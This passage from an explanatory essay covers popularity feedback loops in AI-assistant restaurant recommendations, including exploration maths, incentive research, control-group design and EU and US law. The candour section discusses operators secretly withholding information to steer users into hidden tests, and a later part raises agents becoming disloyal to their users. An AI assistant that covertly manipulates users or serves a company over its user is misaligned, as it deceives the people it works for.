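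| The operator favours its own services or those that pay | Ranking rules, audits and rival agents | Exploration that the same operator controls |
| One business is better | More seats there | Promoting its weaker rivals |

More visit data doesn't correct a shared preference, because the agents' choices never depended on visits. In the freight market, most agents agreed on a favourite on the first day, so another year of data would only measure that favourite's popularity more precisely.

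More choice doesn't make up for missing capacity information either. If 100 agents all prefer a noodle bar with 60 seats and can't see when it is full, adding ten restaurants to their lists still leaves 100 requests for 60 seats. With live capacity figures, the agents would send the last 40 diners elsewhere before they set out. Similarly, a road routing service needs to account for the cars it is about to send.

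### How much exploration stops the loop

Exploration means deliberately sending some demand to little-tried options in order to learn about them. In the two-café model, suppose the fleet sends a share e of its followers to a random café and the rest according to last week's visits, as before. The loop gain at an even split becomes

a × (1 − e) × g

With a = 0.8 and g = 2, the gain is 1.6 without exploration and falls below 1 only if e is above 37.5%. Out of 1,000 customers a week, that means about 300 people get a random café. If one café is worth $2 less to them than the other, half of the 300 lose $2 each, or $300 a week in total. This loss recurs every week, because the exploration has to continue to keep the gain from returning to 1.6. In a city with thousands of restaurants, a random one would often be too far away or serve the wrong food, and people would soon stop following the fleet.

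The fleet needs fewer explorers if it sends them all to whichever café is behind. With equally good cafés and e = 5%, or 40 customers a week, A's lead shrinks as long as its share is below about 53.9%. Sending the same 40 customers at random would leave the gain at 1.52, and the lead would grow. With e = 12%, or 96 customers, even an 89/11 split returns to roughly equal shares in about 33 weeks. Tail-boost works similarly, by moving little-visited restaurants up the list.

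This kind of targeting supports the café that is behind even if its coffee is worse. The fleet can avoid that by using exploration to measure quality and then ranking the cafés on the results. Suppose 50% of first-time visitors return to B and 40% return to A. Sending about 400 randomly chosen followers to each café gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 40 explorers a week, the test takes 20 weeks, and afterwards the fleet needs only occasional checks. The results have to replace visit counts in the ranking, or the loop will continue almost as before.

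### Persuading people to try the unknown café

A fleet can't order anyone to explore. Each diner would rather let others take the risk and read about the result, so self-interested people explore too little, as the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) examines how an adviser who knows what earlier people found can get later people to try an uncertain option.

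One of their examples can be applied to restaurants. Diners arrive one at a time and choose between A and B. A meal at A is worth between −1 and 5 points and a meal at B between −5 and 5, with all values in each range equally likely. The exact values are unknown but the same for every diner. The first diner chooses A because its average is 2 points, compared with 0 for B.

If the assistant publishes what that diner found, the next diner tries B only if A was worth less than 0, which has a one in six chance. Otherwise everyone goes to A forever, even if B is much better. If the assistant instead keeps the result private and recommends B whenever A was worth 1 or less, the chance that someone tests B at this stage doubles to one in three. A diner who gets this recommendation can work out only that A is worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. B is also worth 0 on average, so the diner has no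 reason to refuse.

Later diners have more reason to trust a recommendation of B, since the assistant may already know that B is better. The assistant can then ask them to test B even if A was fairly good. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of people who have to explore stays below a fixed limit, however large the crowd. A fleet with a million users may therefore need hardly more explorers than one with a thousand. This is a strong argument for targeted exploration over a permanent random share. Real cafés need more tests than this because the quality of their meals varies and their chefs leave.

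*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) studies how often an operator can recommend something untested before people stop believing its recommendations. Suppose 40 of 100 new cafés are good, and a visit is worthwhile only if the café has at least a 50% chance of being good. The operator's inspectors identify four of the good ones. The operator recommends those four to everyone and each of the other 96 to a random sixth of its users.

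An average user then gets four genuine recommendations and 16 tests, and six of the tests are good cafés. Ten of the 20 recommendations are therefore good, which is just enough to keep people following them. If the operator recommended all 100 cafés to everyone, only 40% would be good and people would ignore the recommendations. If the operator's inspectors found eight good cafés instead of four, it could test the others on about 29% of users, so paying for inspections lets it explore more.

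In Che and Hörner's full model, the operator runs very few tests at first and more over time. Users know that the operator can't have learned much about a product on the day it is released, so they wouldn't believe a large early campaign.

### The objection about candour

Both schemes depend on people not knowing which recommendations are tests. The diners in the models know the operator's rule, but most real users don't. Kremer and colleagues report that the president of the navigation app Waze acknowledged sometimes sending drivers down a road because the app had no information about it. In TSE's interview *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), Hörner warns that people may lose confidence in a service if they realise it is using them as guinea pigs, and says firms should try to subsidise those who get the bad recommendations. *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (2021)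 adds that selectively withholding information may be morally wrong in some settings.

Secrecy also makes abuse easier. An operator could accept money to promote a café and call the promotion a test. It could rule this out by choosing cafés and explorers by random draw and keeping a log for auditors.

Some ways to explore are more open. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing each person the choices and results of some earlier users, selected in advance. Everything shown is true. Some early users are split into groups that can't see one another's results, so the groups may try different things, and later users learn from several of them. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that never recommends anything it knows to be worse, on average, than what the user would have chosen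 alone. It can still explore enough to approach the best possible result as the number of users grows.

The simplest option is to tell people that a café is untested and offer them a discount to try it. An assistant could write, "We don't know much about this café yet, but you can have $3 off if you try it." If 40 people a week accept, the discounts cost $120 a week. People who accept may be more adventurous than average, so the operator should choose at random which café each volunteer gets. Consent matters even more when an agent makes the booking itself, because the user may never see a recommendation they could turn down.

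### Keeping part of the fleet outside the loop

To find out whether a correction works, an operator needs a control group that doesn't get it. The operator can choose users at random and give them recommendations from a separate copy of the model, which never learns from the main fleet's visits. If the copy is frozen, it will miss new restaurants and keep recommending closed ones. Retraining it only on the control group's visits keeps it current but creates a small feedback loop. An operator with enough users can run both kinds of copy, each with its own control group.

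A small control group can look more concentrated than the main group by chance. If 1,000 equally popular restaurants get 20,000 visits from the main group and 1,000 from the control group, almost every restaurant gets a visit from the main group, but about 37% get none from the control group. The operator should therefore compare the control group with an equally large random sample of visits from the main group.

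Users in both groups also share the same restaurants. If the correction moves diners away from a full noodle bar, people in the control group get the empty seats and have a better evening too, so the difference between the groups understates the correction's benefit.

Applying the correction to whole districts reduces this problem. Suppose the correction raises visits to quiet restaurants by 10% when every customer's assistant uses it, and half of a city's districts have it. If a fifth of each district's diners come from elsewhere, and half of those come from districts with the other version, the correction reaches 90% of customers in the corrected districts and 10% in the control districts. Visits rise by 9% and 1%, so the measured effect is 8% instead of 10%. The operator can adjust for this if it knows where diners live, and leaving out restaurants near the boundaries makes the adjustment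 smaller.

On roads, spillovers can make a correction look much better than it is. Suppose new routing removes 100 cars an hour from one district, and 60 of them move to the control district next door. The gap between the districts changes by 160 cars an hour, although their combined traffic falls by only 40. The city should add up the traffic in both districts, or choose a more distant control district.

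Switching the whole city between the old and new versions avoids the boundaries, but switching daily is too frequent for a popularity loop. With a loop gain of 0.8, about 11% of an old lead remains after ten weeks, so each version would have to run for several months, and the operator should ignore the first part of each period. The operator could instead introduce the correction in one district after another, in random order. This also means no district's restaurants have to stay in the control group permanently.

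### What EU law covers

EU law requires some operators to explain their rankings, avoid favouring their own services and assess risks to society. None of these rules limits how concentrated demand may become.

A 2019 EU regulation made online marketplaces and search engines disclose the main factors behind their rankings, although the European Commission proposed repealing it in 2025. A café owner can learn from such a disclosure that popularity affects rank, but usually can't learn the loop gain. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest services to offer a version of their recommendations without profiling. That protects privacy but could increase crowding, because a list that uses no personal data sends more people to the same places.

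The ban on self-preferencing is in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to services that the European Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and customers. In July 2026, the Commission found that Google Search had broken the ban by ranking Google's own services, including those for local places, more favourably than similar ones from other companies (*Case DMA.100193*, 2026). The search part of the fine was €460 million, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). The finding didn't cover Google's AI summaries.

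The Commission's reasoning could still matter for AI assistants. The Commission treats a group of results as a separate service if people can use it to compare offers and start a purchase, or if Google assembles it from a preselected pool instead of searching the whole web. Rijo points out that the argument about preselected pools could extend to anything built mainly on licensed data. An assistant that recommends products from merchants' feeds might fit that description.

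The ban does little for a café that loses customers to another independent café, because the operator owns neither. The same article of the DMA requires ranking conditions to be fair and non-discriminatory, which could help if the operator applies different standards to similar cafés. But a ranking that rewards every café's visits in the same way may meet that requirement and still create a feedback loop.

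Enforcement has been slow. The rule has applied to Google since March 2024, and the Commission opened its investigation that month, so the decision took 28 months. Many cafés would close in that time. Shortly before the decision, the European consumer organisation BEUC concluded in *Cosmetic compliance* (2026) that Google and other large companies were still likely to be breaking the DMA. Rao's *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search* (2026) reports Google's claim that the changes it had already made to comply led to far fewer bookings.

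The DSA's rules on systemic risk will reach an AI assistant sooner. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties such as assessing and reducing risks. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists risks including illegal content, harm to minors and effects on elections. The list doesn't include loss of customers, though a business might argue that its fundamental rights are at stake.

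*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the new duties will apply to ChatGPT's search function, but that it is unclear how far they extend to ordinary chat. The designation also allows approved researchers to request data from OpenAI, which could help them measure how the assistant ranks and cites sources. This access may be more useful than the risk assessments to researchers who study concentration, but they would have to connect their request to a systemic risk.

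Vermeulen and Lemoine also think that OpenAI could later come under the DMA as a search engine, if it meets the thresholds. The technology industry opposes applying that law to generative AI. *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'* (Peters, 2026) presents an industry group's case for relying on ordinary competition law, which applies after a company has caused harm. Relying on competition law would avoid rules that don't fit a new technology, but a popularity loop could become hard to reverse before anyone proved a violation.

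Regulators have had little chance to test any of these laws on agents that buy things. Such agents weren't yet available in France when its competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined the market for its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). The authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents. Forkast reports that agents are expected to direct 20% to 25% of online traffic by 2030, up from less than 5% now.

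### What US law covers

The United States relies mostly on general laws against deception and monopoly. The Federal Trade Commission accused LendEDU, a financial comparison site, of selling places in rankings that the site described as objective, and settled the case in 2020. The same reasoning would apply to an AI assistant that secretly sold its top recommendation, but not to one that honestly ranked cafés by popularity.

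In September 2025, the judge in the government's case over Google's search monopoly barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals, including for its AI assistant Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google appealed. Sharing data may help rival assistants, but if they all learn from the same people's clicks, they may end up recommending the same things.

| Law | Does it reach AI agents in late 2026? | Could it correct a popularity loop? |
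|---|---|---|
| EU duty to explain rankings | Probably, if the agent works as a search engine or marketplace | It could help reveal one |
| EU ban on self-preferencing | Only as part of a designated service | Only if the loop favours the operator's own services |
| EU systemic-risk duties | ChatGPT's search function from January 2027, with its chat function uncertain | Concentration isn't among the listed risks |
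| US law on deception and monopoly | Yes, case by case | Not unless the operator also deceives people or excludes rivals |

### Agents that answer to their users

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) thought the US was unlikely to pass comprehensive AI or platform regulation, and proposed changing who controls the agents. Unlike a platform agent, which serves the company that runs it, an agent advocate would act only for its user and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud.

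This would remove much of an operator's power over the station café. If 400 customers each had an advocate that made its own choice, no company could threaten to send them all next door. The popularity loop might also weaken, because each advocate could learn from its own user's visits without adding them to a shared log. But the advocates would still read many of the same reviews, so the loop through web pages would remain.

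The proposal would be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to provide public access to computing power and to capable AI models that platforms don't own, because they expect it will be some time before a user's device can run a good enough agent. They also want competition rules that stop platforms from blocking advocates. The courts have not settled whether platforms can block them in Amazon's case against Perplexity. To prevent fraud and collusion, agents would need credentials and independent clearing houses for their transactions.

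Even then, an advocate might not stay loyal. Researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that an agent follows its user's interests, and a company that starts with loyal agents could later decide to earn more from businesses. Many people may also prefer a platform's agent for its convenience. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attempts to decentralise digital services have often failed.

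Independent agents may still choose alike, especially if they run on the same open model and know little about their users. Using different models may not help enough, judging by the freight market with agents from three vendors. Kapoor and colleagues concede that advocates don't address correlated failures, and their proposal mainly targets the power of platforms. A city would still need to give the agents live capacity information, since no single operator would see all the requests in time to spread them out.

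Loyal agents could also make exploration harder. An agent that serves only its user has no reason to try an untested café for the benefit of strangers, and would do better to wait for their reviews. The hidden tests in Kremer and colleagues' model might work less well, because a capable agent could look for the missing information elsewhere. A $3 discount would still work if it made the visit worthwhile for the user.
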